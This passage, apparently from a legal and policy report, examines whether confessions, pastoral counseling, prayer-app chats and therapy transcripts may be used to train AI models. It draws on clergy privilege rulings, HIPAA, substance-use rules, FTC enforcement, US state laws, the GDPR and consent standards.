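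The Abuse Survivors Coalition (2026) condemned the decision, and Tim Lennon, one of its advocates, said it would put more children at risk. Gutiérrez, in *Church doctrine, not courts, define confession says Arizona Supreme Court*, notes that the decision also has implications for the Catholic seal of confession.

On August 12, 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court decided *Mario Rodriguez-Ramirez v. State of Arizona*. Rodriguez-Ramirez, the founder of a Phoenix church, was accused of sexually abusing a 13-year-old girl. He discussed the allegations privately with his co-pastor and brother-in-law, Jose Padron, who secretly recorded him making admissions and shared the recording with the girl's family and church members. Rodriguez-Ramirez asked the trial court to exclude the recording as a privileged confession.

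The court held that someone who claims this privilege in a criminal case must establish four things:

- The communication was a confession, meaning a confidential admission of a crime, sin or fault by someone seeking spiritual absolution, consolation or guidance.
- The listener was a member of the clergy under the church's own rules.
- The speaker reasonably believed that the listener was acting as a spiritual leader.
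- The confession followed the church's rules, customs or practices.

Rodriguez-Ramirez did not meet the first requirement for the privilege. The trial judge had found that he wanted to protect his reputation, plan for the church's future and avoid prosecution, and the two men had discussed whether he should flee. Ending the conversation in prayer did not make it a confession. The court added that a penitent can lose the privilege through conduct inconsistent with it, but it did not need to decide whether Rodriguez-Ramirez had done so.

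The two rulings are in some tension. In *Doe*, the court deferred to the church's view that Adams had confessed and said that any further inquiry would be doctrinal. In *Rodriguez-Ramirez*, it upheld a trial judge's own finding about what the speaker wanted. The Arizona Supreme Court answered that the purpose of a conversation is a question of fact, which a judge can decide without interpreting doctrine. That approach works well for a conversation about fleeing the state, but it would be harder to apply if a church taught that every admission to a pastor was a confession, whatever the speaker's motive.

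Neither ruling gives a penitent a claim against a church that passes a recording to a developer. In *Lightman v. Flaum* (2001), New York's highest court dismissed a woman's claim for breach of confidence against two rabbis who had given sworn statements in her divorce case about things she had told them. The rabbis maintained that Jewish law required them to speak. The court held that the clergy privilege is a rule of evidence and does not create a duty that a congregant can sue to enforce.

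### Washington's reporting law

Washington State tried to remove the protection that Arizona's court upheld. In May 2025 it enacted a law requiring clergy to report child abuse, with no exception for confession. Catholic bishops sued because a priest who reported what he heard in confession would be excommunicated. In July a federal judge blocked the state from requiring such reports from the priests, partly because the state excused others, including certain lawyers, from reporting.

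Washington gave up only part of the proposal, although *State supreme court rules in case of two bishops who were silent* describes it as permanently withdrawn. Under an agreement reached that October, the state does not enforce the duty to report abuse when clergy learn of it solely through confession or its equivalent in their faith. They must still report abuse that they learn of in other ways.

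Much of the disagreement depends on whether abusers would confess to a priest who had to report them. If they would not, the law would protect few children and would force priests to choose between obeying the state and obeying their Church. Adams's case is evidence on the other side, because he admitted the abuse several times to several people, about six years before investigators found the video. Therapists generally have to report child abuse, and abusers still sometimes tell them about it. But a Catholic priest cannot accept the same duty, because the seal of confession has no exception for preventing harm.

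### Pastoral counseling and prayer requests

Most religious counseling takes place outside sacramental confession. In Catholic spiritual direction, for example, a believer regularly discusses her conscience and faith with a priest, a member of a religious order or a layperson. The Apostolic Penitentiary says that these conversations must also be kept secret, but it bases this partly on the believer's right to privacy and calls them only analogous to confession. It treats ordinary professional secrets separately and allows people to reveal them in exceptional cases if nothing else would prevent very great harm.

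The health privacy law HIPAA does not normally cover a pastor who counsels a couple as part of his ministry. Prayer requests are even less private, because many are meant to be shared. A member might ask a prayer group to pray for her sister, who has relapsed into drinking. The sister may not know about the request, so a church that later wanted to use it for training would need to consider her consent as well as the member's.

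### Gloo's terms

Churches increasingly keep such material in commercial software. Gloo, a company in Boulder, Colorado, sells technology to churches, charities and addiction recovery programs. Gloo acknowledges in its *Data Privacy FAQ*, last revised in 2023, that it may handle sensitive information about faith, family, health and finances. According to an article quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Gloo unveiled a prototype chatbot in September 2024, along with a language model tuned for Christian use.

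The terms for Gloo's AI Studio products, effective August 11, 2025, let Gloo use a customer's content to develop its products, including by "training or refining our models". The content includes users' prompts and the answers. Customers can opt out through their account settings, but the terms call the license irrevocable and do not specify whether a later opt-out covers material Gloo has already used.

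The customer, typically a church, controls the setting, and the congregant whose story a pastor types in cannot change it. Gloo's general terms, revised in 2022, make the customer responsible for obtaining all necessary consents and for deciding whether it has a duty to report abuse. The terms also give no rights to anyone outside the agreement, so a congregant whose pastor never asked her permission could not use them to enforce the consent requirement against either the church or Gloo.

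The AI Studio terms prohibit customers from submitting health information protected by HIPAA. The ban would cover a clinic's therapy transcript but not a pastor's notes on the same person's depression, which HIPAA usually does not protect.

It is less clear how much of a church's other data the training license covers. The AI Studio terms define content to include everything that counts as the customer's content under Gloo's general terms, which cover all of its products. Read literally, the license could cover text messages that a church sends or receives through Gloo. But the AI Studio terms apply to the use of AI products, so a narrower reading is at least as natural. Gloo's separate text messaging terms, effective September 4, 2026, contain no clause on AI training and do not settle the point.

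Gloo's *Content Provider Terms*, dated January 22, 2026, still incorporate the AI Studio terms. They govern a marketplace through which customers license material to other companies, and they treat an offer as accepted if the customer does not answer within five business days. The customer must promise that it has permission from any individuals the material refers to. A church that uploaded only sermons would have little risk of breaking this promise unless a sermon included a story from pastoral counseling.

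Much of what churches want from these tools does not require training. According to a March 2026 announcement by Gloo, AI Studio offers models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and can look up passages in an organization's own documents when it answers. A church can use the lookup feature with the training setting switched off.

### Prayer apps and religious chatbots

People have brought religious questions to chatbots since the 1960s. Users asked Eliza, an early chatbot built at MIT, "Are you God?", the scholar Margarita Guillory told Barlow in an interview for *Should You Talk to God Using an App?* (2026). The Vatican's communications council wrote in *The Church and Internet* (2002) that there are no sacraments on the Internet. What a user tells a chatbot is therefore not sacramental confession, and the seal of confession does not apply to the chatbot's logs.

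The main protection is usually the app's privacy policy, and these policies vary. PrayBloom's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists prayer records, AI counseling chats and email addresses among the data the app collects. WiseInWord's *Privacy Policy* (2026) prohibits the company from training models on user data without explicit consent, but allows staff to review conversations anonymously for quality. Mozilla's *Glorify* (2022) quotes a prayer app's policy that described users' personal information as "a business asset"; the app had raised $40 million.

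European law gives users more protection. Praize (2026), a prayer app whose policy names Estonia's data protection authority as its supervisor, tells users that their prayers may reveal religious beliefs, which EU law treats as especially sensitive data. *MessAIah* (2026), an essay about congregations led by AI, proposes data protection specifically for "confessional content" and separating an AI ministry's spiritual operations from its commercial ones. That separation would address Glorify's wording more directly than a better consent form would.

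### One admission in three settings

Suppose the married woman from the earlier examples lives in Arizona and her husband has filed for divorce. She says "I have been seeing someone from work" to a priest, a pastor and an app.

In sacramental confession, the priest may not record or repeat what a woman confesses, so a developer gets no training data from him. If her husband's lawyer calls the priest as a witness, she can invoke Arizona's privilege to block his testimony. If she consents to it, the privilege no longer protects him, but the seal of confession still forbids him to answer, and a judge might punish him for refusing.

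A court would probably treat a woman's admission to a Protestant pastor as a confession if she came to ask how to make things right with God and her husband, and if the church customarily keeps such talks private. It probably would not if she only wanted to know whether she could keep her job running the Sunday school.

After counseling a congregant, a pastor may type a summary of the conversation into a Gloo AI product to draft a follow-up letter. Unless the church has opted out, Gloo's terms allow it to train on what he typed. The congregant should not lose her privilege as a result, because it belongs to her and the pastor acted without her consent. But the privilege gives her no way to have the text removed from the training data.

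When a woman confides in a prayer app's chatbot, no member of the clergy hears her, so the clergy-penitent privilege does not apply. Her husband's lawyer can ask her to produce the chat from her own account. WiseInWord's policy would require her explicit consent before the company trained on the chat. Another app might rely on the terms she accepted at sign-up. If the app passed her message to a minister who wrote back, she could argue that she had confided in clergy, but she would have to show that the minister's church treats such messages as confidential spiritual communications.

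## What privacy law allows and forbids

Privilege gave the married woman no claim against a company that trains on her words. Privacy law might give her one, but in the United States that depends more on who holds the record than on what she said. HIPAA probably applies if her therapist's software vendor has the transcript, but it usually doesn't if she typed the same words into a consumer app. In that case she has to rely on state law and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

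### Who has to follow HIPAA

HIPAA's Privacy Rule applies to "covered entities", which HHS defines as health plans, health care clearinghouses, and providers who conduct certain standard transactions electronically. For a therapist, that usually means billing an insurer. A therapist who takes only cash and never conducts such a transaction may be outside HIPAA. The rule also binds business associates, the contractors that handle patient information for a covered entity.

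Suppose the woman's therapist bills insurers and uses an AI note-taker. The vendor is then a business associate, and the transcript is protected health information, the rule's term for identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care. Even a nonmedical statement like "I have been seeing someone from work" is protected when it appears under her name in a therapy record.

### Whether a transcript counts as psychotherapy notes

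HIPAA gives its strongest protection to psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps in a separate file on her sessions. *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) defines them to include notes in any medium. A transcript documents a conversation more fully than notes do, so a therapist who stored one in a separate file could argue that it qualifies as a psychotherapy note.

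HHS's commentary, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, suggests that most transcripts do not qualify as psychotherapy notes. HHS gave these notes special treatment partly because they are a therapist's personal memory aids and of little use to anyone else. Notes do not qualify if the therapist routinely shares them, or if they are the only source of information critical to treatment or payment. An AI note-taker produces a transcript so that software can draft the official record from it. If the vendor also keeps a copy to improve its product, the transcript is clearly useful to someone besides the therapist. Text-therapy messages fit the definition even less well, because the client has them too.

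HHS wrote the commentary in 2000, long before AI note-takers, and a court could still extend the definition to a transcript that only the therapist can open. But the extra protection would not cover a copy of the same words stored elsewhere. A therapist's private notes about the affair can therefore be better protected than a record of everything the woman said about it.

### When the client has to authorize a use

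Under *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a covered entity needs the client's written authorization for almost any use or disclosure of records classified as psychotherapy notes. That includes sending them to another provider for treatment, as HHS's *Does the HIPAA Privacy Rule permit a covered entity to disclose psychotherapy* confirms. The exception for "training programs" covers students, trainees and practitioners learning to counsel under supervision, so a developer could not rely on it to train a model. No exception mentions de-identification, so the rule, read literally, requires authorization even to remove names from the notes.

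A therapist can use an ordinary transcript without the patient's authorization for treatment, payment and "health care operations". Operations include quality improvement, so a clinic might argue that it can train a model on its own transcripts to draft better notes for its own therapists. The argument is much weaker for a vendor that wants to sell the model to other clinics, because "operations" means the covered entity's own activities. Research generally needs authorization unless a review board waives it. A clinic that sells identifiable transcripts needs an authorization that discloses the payment.

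A valid authorization is much more specific than a typical app's terms of service. It must describe the information, name who will disclose and receive it (at least by category), and state each purpose and an expiration date or event. The client must sign it, and if the provider requested the authorization, the provider must give her a copy. The form must also state that the recipient may pass the information on and that HIPAA may no longer protect it. With narrow exceptions, the therapist cannot refuse to treat her if she declines to sign.

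A client can revoke her authorization in writing, but the revocation does not apply to anything the provider has already done in reliance on the authorization. If a developer has finished training by then, revocation would stop further disclosures but would not clearly require anyone to retrain the model. An authorization for research also does not have to expire.

### How a vendor can use transcripts without asking the client

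A vendor can avoid the authorization requirement for ordinary transcripts by de-identifying them. HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it* explains that de-identifying a record is itself a use of protected health information, so a business associate can do it only if its contract with the provider allows it. The Privacy Rule no longer restricts a properly de-identified record, so the vendor can use it for any purpose, subject to other laws. HIPAA's Security Rule does not require safeguards for it either, according to HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified*.

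The woman is not a party to that contract, which her therapist may have accepted with one click. A single clause in it can move her transcript under rules that no longer require her signature or anything else from her.

ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports, for example, that SimplePractice, which says 250,000 therapists use its services, began retaining de-identified transcripts from its AI note-taker in 2026. Retention is on by default for therapists who first enabled the tool on or after June 16 and off by default for earlier users. SimplePractice offers a sample consent form for clients, but the therapist controls the setting and can change it for all clients, one client or one session.

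ClearHealthCosts questioned whether this complies with HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, which limits the use of protected health information to what a purpose requires. SimplePractice replied that it does not use protected health information to improve the tool, because it de-identifies every transcript first. That is a good answer for the later product work, but it does not cover the de-identification step, which HHS considers itself a use of that information.

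SimplePractice also told ClearHealthCosts that it uses the transcripts to improve the instructions that guide its note-taker, and that "no AI system learns directly from session content". HIPAA does not impose that limit. If the company had properly de-identified the transcripts and later decided to train on them, the main legal obstacles would be its own statements and contracts.

### Safe Harbor and expert determination

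Safe Harbor, one of HIPAA's two methods for de-identifying a record, requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, account numbers, voice prints and full-face photographs. Dates must be reduced to the year, and places smaller than a state must be removed, although the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Ages over 89 become "90 or older". The final category covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

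The list applies to identifiers of the patient and of her relatives, employers and household members. If the woman mentions her husband's name and her employer's, the vendor must remove both. The man she is seeing is a coworker, so he is in none of those groups. HHS confirms that other people's names must be removed only if the provider knows that they could identify the patient. A transcript could therefore comply with the list and still name him as the man she is having an affair with.

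Safe Harbor also requires that the provider have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information, alone or with other information, to identify the patient. HHS interprets this as clear and direct knowledge. A provider would fail the test if it left in the record that a patient was the former president of the state university, or had given birth to an unusually large number of children in a case that made the news. Knowing about studies in which researchers re-identified similar data does not count. The test works better for billing tables than for therapy transcripts, where identifying details are scattered through the patient's story and a company that processes the transcripts automatically may never notice them.

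HHS applies the same list to free text, where providers must remove an identifier wherever it appears if it is recognizable as one. In an example from its guidance, an intake note contains only the words "Newark, NJ". The provider may leave them in because nobody can tell whether they give the patient's address or the place where she had a car accident. HHS also warns that narratives about a patient's history or lifestyle may make her easy to identify.

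Expert determination replaces the list with a judgment about risk. Someone with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify the patient from the record, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HIPAA sets no number for "very small", but the expert must document the methods and results.

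This method suits transcripts better because the expert has to consider the whole story, including the coworker's name. Training makes the anticipated recipient harder to identify. The expert can assess a small group under contract if only the developer's engineers will see the transcripts, but if the developer plans to release a model that might repeat passages, a careful expert would have to consider everyone who uses the model.

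HHS accepts that both de-identification methods leave some risk of re-identification, which it calls very small but not zero. A later section examines how small the risk is for therapy transcripts. Whatever the risk, HIPAA does not require the recipient of de-identified data to promise not to re-identify anyone. If a covered entity or business associate works out whom a record is about, HIPAA protects that record again. A developer outside HIPAA would not normally become subject to it by doing the same.

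### Substance-use treatment records

A separate federal regulation, known as Part 2, protects records of treatment for drug and alcohol problems. HHS says it responds to the concern that fear of discrimination and prosecution keeps people out of treatment. Part 2 applies to federally assisted programs that hold themselves out as providing such treatment. *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* in the eCFR (2026) counts taking part in Medicare or having tax-exempt status as federal assistance. If the sister who relapsed into drinking attends a nonprofit addiction clinic, Part 2 covers her records, including texts and voice mails. It would not cover a general therapist's notes merely because a client mentioned drinking.

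Part 2 used to require much more specific consent than HIPAA. A 2024 rule lets a patient sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. HIPAA-covered providers and business associates that receive records under this consent can generally share them again as HIPAA allows. The rule's compliance date was February 16, 2026. HHS's civil enforcement program took effect the same day, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS OCR Announces Civil Enforcement Program for Confidentiality of Substance Use* (2026).

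The change makes the sister's records easier to reuse. Part 2 uses HIPAA's definition of health care operations, which includes creating de-identified data. A form she signs at intake could therefore lead to a developer holding her de-identified transcript. Part 2's restrictions on disclosure apply to records that would identify her as having a substance use disorder, so they would not apply to the transcript once it was properly de-identified.

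The 2024 rule added protection for a counselor's separate notes on a session. Under *Uses and Disclosures With Patient Consent* in the eCFR (2026), using or disclosing these notes requires the patient's separate consent, and a program cannot make treatment depend on that consent. The rule's definition of these notes closely follows HIPAA's definition of psychotherapy notes, so an AI transcript would have the same trouble meeting it.

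Part 2 remains much stricter than HIPAA about legal proceedings. Without the patient's consent or a court order, nobody can use the records to investigate or prosecute her, or as evidence against her in a civil case. This restriction applies to anyone who obtains the records, including a software vendor. It would help the sister in a custody dispute, but it does not address training language models.

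### A chat log outside HIPAA

Suppose the woman instead confides in a consumer chatbot that no health provider or insurer supplied. The company behind it is usually neither a covered entity nor a business associate, so HIPAA's rules on authorization and de-identification don't apply.

The FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, so a company that promised to keep chats private and then trained on them would be an obvious target. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Unfairness is harder to prove for training, especially without evidence that a conversation leaked. Section 5 has no general requirement to get consent before training, and a company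 that clearly disclosed the practice from the start would be in a fairly strong position.

Companies often start with narrow terms of service and later want broader ones. In *AI (and other) Companies* (FTC, 2024), the FTC warned that changing terms quietly could be unfair or deceptive. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024) quotes the agency's concern about telling consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment", and AI training is one of the FTC's examples. The warning is guidance, not a binding rule. It matters most for old conversations, because a company that trains on chats from before the change takes a bigger risk than one that applies the new terms only to later chats.

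The Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records, which can include health apps. Amendments that took effect in July 2024 clarified that a breach includes a company's own unauthorized disclosure of health data as well as a hack. The company must then notify the affected users, the FTC and, in larger cases, the media. If a counseling app sent identifiable chats to an outside developer without permission, the rule could require it to notify those users. The rule is less likely to apply to in-house training, because no outsider acquires the data. It also covers only records with the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources, so a simple chatbot might not qualify.

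### BetterHelp and Cerebral

The FTC's best-known cases about online therapy concerned advertising. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, which connects clients with human therapists, had disclosed email addresses, IP addresses and health questionnaire answers to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest after promising to keep such data private. In 2023 the agency finalized an order requiring BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million and banning it from sharing health data for advertising.

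The allegations against BetterHelp did not involve session transcripts or model training. However, the order requires BetterHelp to get affirmative express consent before it discloses personal information to certain third parties for any purpose. This requirement could cover sending transcripts to an outside AI developer, but it would not obviously cover BetterHelp training a model itself.

Healthcare Dive reports that the FTC accused Cerebral, a telehealth company that offers mental health care, of giving sensitive data on nearly 3.2 million consumers to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. The FTC also alleged poor security and misleading cancellation policies. In April 2024, it announced a proposed order that would require Cerebral to pay more than $7 million.

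Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Health Privacy Enforcement Action Against Telehealth Company Cerebral* says the proposed order would require Cerebral to delete consumers' information that it had not collected for treatment, payment or health care operations, along with models and tools derived from that information, unless the consumers consented to the company keeping it. This is a large exception for counseling records, because Cerebral would have collected therapy transcripts for treatment. It might therefore be allowed to keep a model trained on transcripts but have to delete one built from advertising data.

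### Orders to delete a model

The FTC had required companies to delete models before. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models built from users' photos, after the FTC alleged that it had misled people about the feature and kept photos from deactivated accounts. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

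These were settlements, so they bind only the companies that signed them, and neither concerned a language model. But the reasoning readily applies to one, because a company that kept the model would keep much of the benefit of data it should never have used. A developer that had trained a counseling model with a separate LoRA correction would lose only the correction, while one that had mixed the sessions into pretraining might have to start again.

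Such an order also depends on the FTC bringing a case. The woman cannot sue under Section 5 herself, so state law may matter more to her.

### State laws on who may offer therapy

Several states have passed laws that regulate AI therapy rather than privacy. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals and forbids them to let AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counseling and peer support. California passed two laws in 2025. One bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is behind them, and the other requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

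None of these provisions regulates what a company can do with a transcript. A company could comply with all of them and still train on every conversation its chatbot has. It could also stop offering therapy in Illinois and keep training on conversations it had already collected.

The one rule in the Illinois act that affects data covers therapists who use AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session. They must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what specific purpose, and must get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Consent to note-taking would be a poor basis for model training, because training is a different purpose. An older Illinois statute makes mental health records and communications confidential and allows people to sue over violations.

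### State laws on health data

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI. It also bars them, with a few exceptions, from selling or sharing a Utah user's identifiable health information or what the user types. One exception allows sharing with a contractor that helps the chatbot work, under privacy protections modeled on HIPAA. The law restricts giving conversations to others, so it does not clearly stop the chatbot's own developer from training on them.

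Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) comes closer to regulating training itself. A company needs consent to collect health data beyond what is necessary for the product the consumer asked for. The act defines "collect" to include processing data in any manner, which would naturally cover training a model. The woman asked for a conversation about her marriage, and the chatbot app can provide that without training on it, so on this reading the company needs her consent. She can also demand deletion and sue under the state's consumer protection law. But the act doesn't help her with her therapist's note-taker, because it exempts information that HIPAA protects and data de-identified from that information to HIPAA's standard.

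In 2022, California extended its medical confidentiality law to apps and websites that market themselves as mental health services. Unless an exception applies or the patient expressly authorizes it, these companies may not use identifiable medical information for purposes that aren't necessary to provide the patient with health care. Training a general product on that information would be hard to justify under that rule. The law probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot if its maker doesn't market it for mental health, even if someone uses it only for that.

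California also generally prohibits anyone from re-identifying de-identified patient information, and it requires contracts to sell or license such information to forbid re-identification. These rules fill part of the gap that HIPAA leaves when a transcript reaches a developer.

### Special-category data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether a therapist, a church or an app company holds it. Article 9 prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, including data about health, religious beliefs and a person's sex life, unless an exception applies. The woman's message about her affair would fall into a special category even if she had typed it into an ordinary chatbot and never mentioned her health.

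A developer also needs a general legal basis under Article 6, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not override. A legitimate interest alone is not enough for special-category data. The health care exception covers the therapist's treatment of the woman, but it would be hard to extend to building a commercial model. The scientific research exception requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned. Most companies would therefore need explicit consent.

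The client cannot consent for the other people she discusses. Her statement that her coworker is having an affair is data about his sex life if anyone can identify him. A developer would have to remove what identifies him or rely on an exception other than consent. HIPAA's Safe Harbor, by contrast, does not require removing his name to protect him.

The GDPR has no equivalent of Safe Harbor's list. Data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, so a transcript without any of the 18 identifiers may still be personal data if the client's story makes her identifiable. The EU's Court of Justice refined this test in September 2025, in a case about the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency. It held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for the organization that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic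 way to identify anyone. A developer that received coded transcripts could use that argument, but it would have to show that the text itself did not make people identifiable.

### The European opinion on AI models

The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. The board answered in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that it depends on the model. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood of extracting training data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries must both be insignificant, taking into account all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. A developer that claims anonymity should be able to document it, for example with results of tests against known attacks.

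The opinion also covers models trained unlawfully. If personal data remains in the model and the same company keeps using the model, the original violation may make the later use unlawful too. A different company that deploys the model should check how the developer got the data. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the board concluded that the earlier violation should not affect whether that operation is lawful. Regulators can still punish the developer for the training, and the board lists erasing the dataset or the model among the possible measures.

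The board's position is more lenient than the FTC's deletion orders in one respect. The FTC made Everalbum delete models built from data the company had allegedly misused, whether or not anyone could recover a photo from them. Under the board's reasoning, a company that unlawfully trained a model on therapy sessions might be able to keep operating it if nobody could extract the sessions. But the board did not analyze special-category data, so a developer cannot assume that the board's discussion of legitimate interests applies to counseling records.

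In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make AI training easier. The proposal included a limited exception for special-category data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. This exception would help a developer that had accidentally collected someone's account of therapy from the internet, but not one that set out to train on therapy transcripts.

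## Consent to the reuse of counseling conversations

Several of the laws in the previous section let a company train on a client's words if she agrees, but they differ on what counts as agreeing. HIPAA requires a signed form that states a purpose. A consumer app may ask only that she accept its terms before she starts typing. That agreement is far easier to collect, but it shows much less about what she wants.

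### Five standards, from weakest to strongest

| Standard | What the client learns | What she can refuse | What she can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted terms of service | Whatever the terms disclose, if she reads them | Only the whole service | Whatever the company or state law lets her delete |
| Opt-out default | That a setting exists, if someone points it out | The reuse, once she finds the setting | Usually future use only |
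| Separate opt-in | The reuse, described in its own question | The reuse, while keeping the service | Future use, and past use if the company promised that |
| Signed authorization | The information, the recipient, each purpose and an expiration date or event | The reuse, usually without losing treatment | Future disclosures, but nothing already done in reliance on the form |
| Research consent with ethics review | The purpose, risks, benefits and limits of confidentiality, with a chance to ask questions | Taking part | Further participation, and data already collected if the study allows it |

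Under the first two standards, a client who uses the service and does nothing else has agreed. Opt-out consent is especially weak in therapy software such as SimplePractice, where a client has to ask her therapist to change the default.

With an opt-in, a company can use a client's conversations only if the client agrees, but a box labeled "help us improve" doesn't make clear what the client is agreeing to. A signed authorization requires the company to name the recipient and the purpose, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the project is worth doing. With research consent, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, normally has to make that judgment and approve the study before researchers approach anyone.

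A draft of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) would require psychologists to give two new warnings to people whose research data goes into a shared dataset: that researchers may use the data for purposes not originally intended, and that someone may be able to re-identify them.

A review board can also waive consent. The Common Rule, the US regulation for federally supported research on people, allows this only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers who want identifiable records must also show that they could not practicably use de-identified ones. The rule generally does not cover existing records if the researchers cannot readily tell who the records are about.

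Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, writes that review boards routinely exempt de-identified data from consent requirements. A client whose transcript goes into an approved study may therefore be told less about it than someone who clicked through an app's terms, because the board has made the decision for her. Many companies have no such board, as Eysenbach notes, so a company that relies on the research exemption may be skipping the review that is supposed to justify it.

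The APA draft is somewhat stricter about waivers. It would let psychologists do archival research without consent only if they protect confidentiality and the research would not reasonably be expected to cause distress or endanger a participant's job, finances or reputation. A transcript about an affair could damage the client's reputation, so a waiver would depend on how sure the researchers were that nobody could identify them. Eysenbach also cites a 2024 paper arguing that de-identification alone may not justify skipping consent in digital mental health. The paper recommends that researchers be open about how they use the data, give people a way to withdraw it, and let those affected help design the study.

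### Asking someone who is in counseling

Consent means little unless the person understands the request, can refuse freely, agrees to a specific purpose and can later withdraw. Each of these conditions is harder to meet in counseling.

Distress makes it harder for clients to understand what they are consenting to. Someone who is thinking of suicide will not study a data policy, and calmer clients often don't either. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told NPR that people scroll through consent forms without reading them or feel pressured to agree. She thinks therapists should always talk with the client about a recording.

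Timing is a less obvious problem, because therapists usually collect signatures at the first appointment, before either person knows what the client will say. Suppose a married woman came to therapy because she was sleeping badly, signed a form that allowed training, and mentioned an affair two months later. She understood the form, but she hadn't expected it to cover a conversation about the affair. A developer could address this by asking for her consent again after treatment ends and letting her read the transcript before she decides.

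Clients can find it hard to choose freely when they depend on the person asking. Molly Quinn, the librarian whose therapist recorded her with an AI note-taker before she had agreed to it, froze for a moment when she noticed and then kept talking. She objected only afterward, by canceling her next appointment. Her therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn told NPR that "the trust was gone", and she found another therapist. A therapist could easily have mistaken her lack of objection during the session for agreement. Model training does nothing for the client's own care, so someone other than the therapist could make the request and keep the answer from the therapist.

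If a model has a narrow use, the developer can state a specific purpose that the client can accept or reject, such as "We will use your sessions to fine-tune a model that helps trainee therapists practice." A general-purpose model has no comparable purpose, since its users might ask it for marriage advice or marketing copy. The client could knowingly accept such open-ended use, but only if the developer discloses on the consent form that it cannot list the uses.

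Clients can effectively withdraw consent until training begins, because the developer can still delete the transcript. After that, the developer can easily undo the training only if it stored the resulting weight changes separately, in a LoRA adapter. Researchers are working on "unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular text from a trained model. A fair consent form would give the date training starts and explain what withdrawing later can still achieve.

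### Minors, couples, groups and people outside the room

For a minor, a parent or guardian normally gives permission and the child assents, meaning she agrees as far as she understands. The 2026 draft code of the American Counseling Association (ACA) would apply this approach to disclosures. Counselors would seek permission from an appropriate third party and inform the young client at her level of understanding.

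Parental consent is poorly suited to model training. A teenager may be in counseling because of something she cannot tell her parents, yet they would be deciding whether to allow the use of a transcript they should not read. Her refusal should be enough to keep the transcript out of the training data. If she agrees, the developer should ask her again when she becomes an adult. Asking again is useful only if the developer has not yet trained on her records or can still remove them.

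In couples counseling, the ACA draft treats both partners as the client unless they agree otherwise, so one partner's consent should not be enough to release the session. Removing the other partner's words would not help much, because a remaining line such as "I'm sorry you found the messages" reveals a good deal about the person who found them. In group therapy, one member's refusal can make a whole session unusable. If developers asked the group together, members who had not yet agreed could feel pressured by those who had.

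Nobody can get consent from everyone a client talks about. Suppose a woman has told her therapist about an affair with a coworker. Neither her husband nor the coworker knows she has discussed them, and asking for their consent would expose the affair. Therapy depends on clients being free to discuss other people without permission, and the therapist's confidentiality protects those people too. Training a model on these conversations uses their stories outside that confidential setting, even if the client has consented.

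### What the professional codes require

The main professional codes all require therapists to get a client's permission before recording a session. They give much less guidance on what happens to the recording once a software company has it.

Psychologists in the United States still work under an APA code last amended in 2016. *Ethics Committee Presents*, a program for the APA's August 2026 convention, describes the code's revision as continuing. Several rules in the December 2024 draft would bear on training. Psychologists would have to tell clients how the information they obtain will probably be used and who will have access to it. If circumstances changed, they would have to update the client and, if relevant, get new consent. A therapist whose note-taking vendor began training on transcripts would therefore have to raise the subject again. Before adopting a tool, the therapist would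 also need a reasonable understanding of who owns the data and who handles it.

The draft's rule for teaching is less strict. A psychologist who presents confidential material for professional education may either get written consent or make reasonable efforts to anonymize it. A developer could argue that training a model is also teaching, so anonymizing should be enough. The argument has some merit, because the profession has long accepted that future clients may benefit from disguised cases. But a developer may train on thousands of complete transcripts and release the model to the public, whereas a psychologist chooses which parts of a case to present, usually to colleagues.

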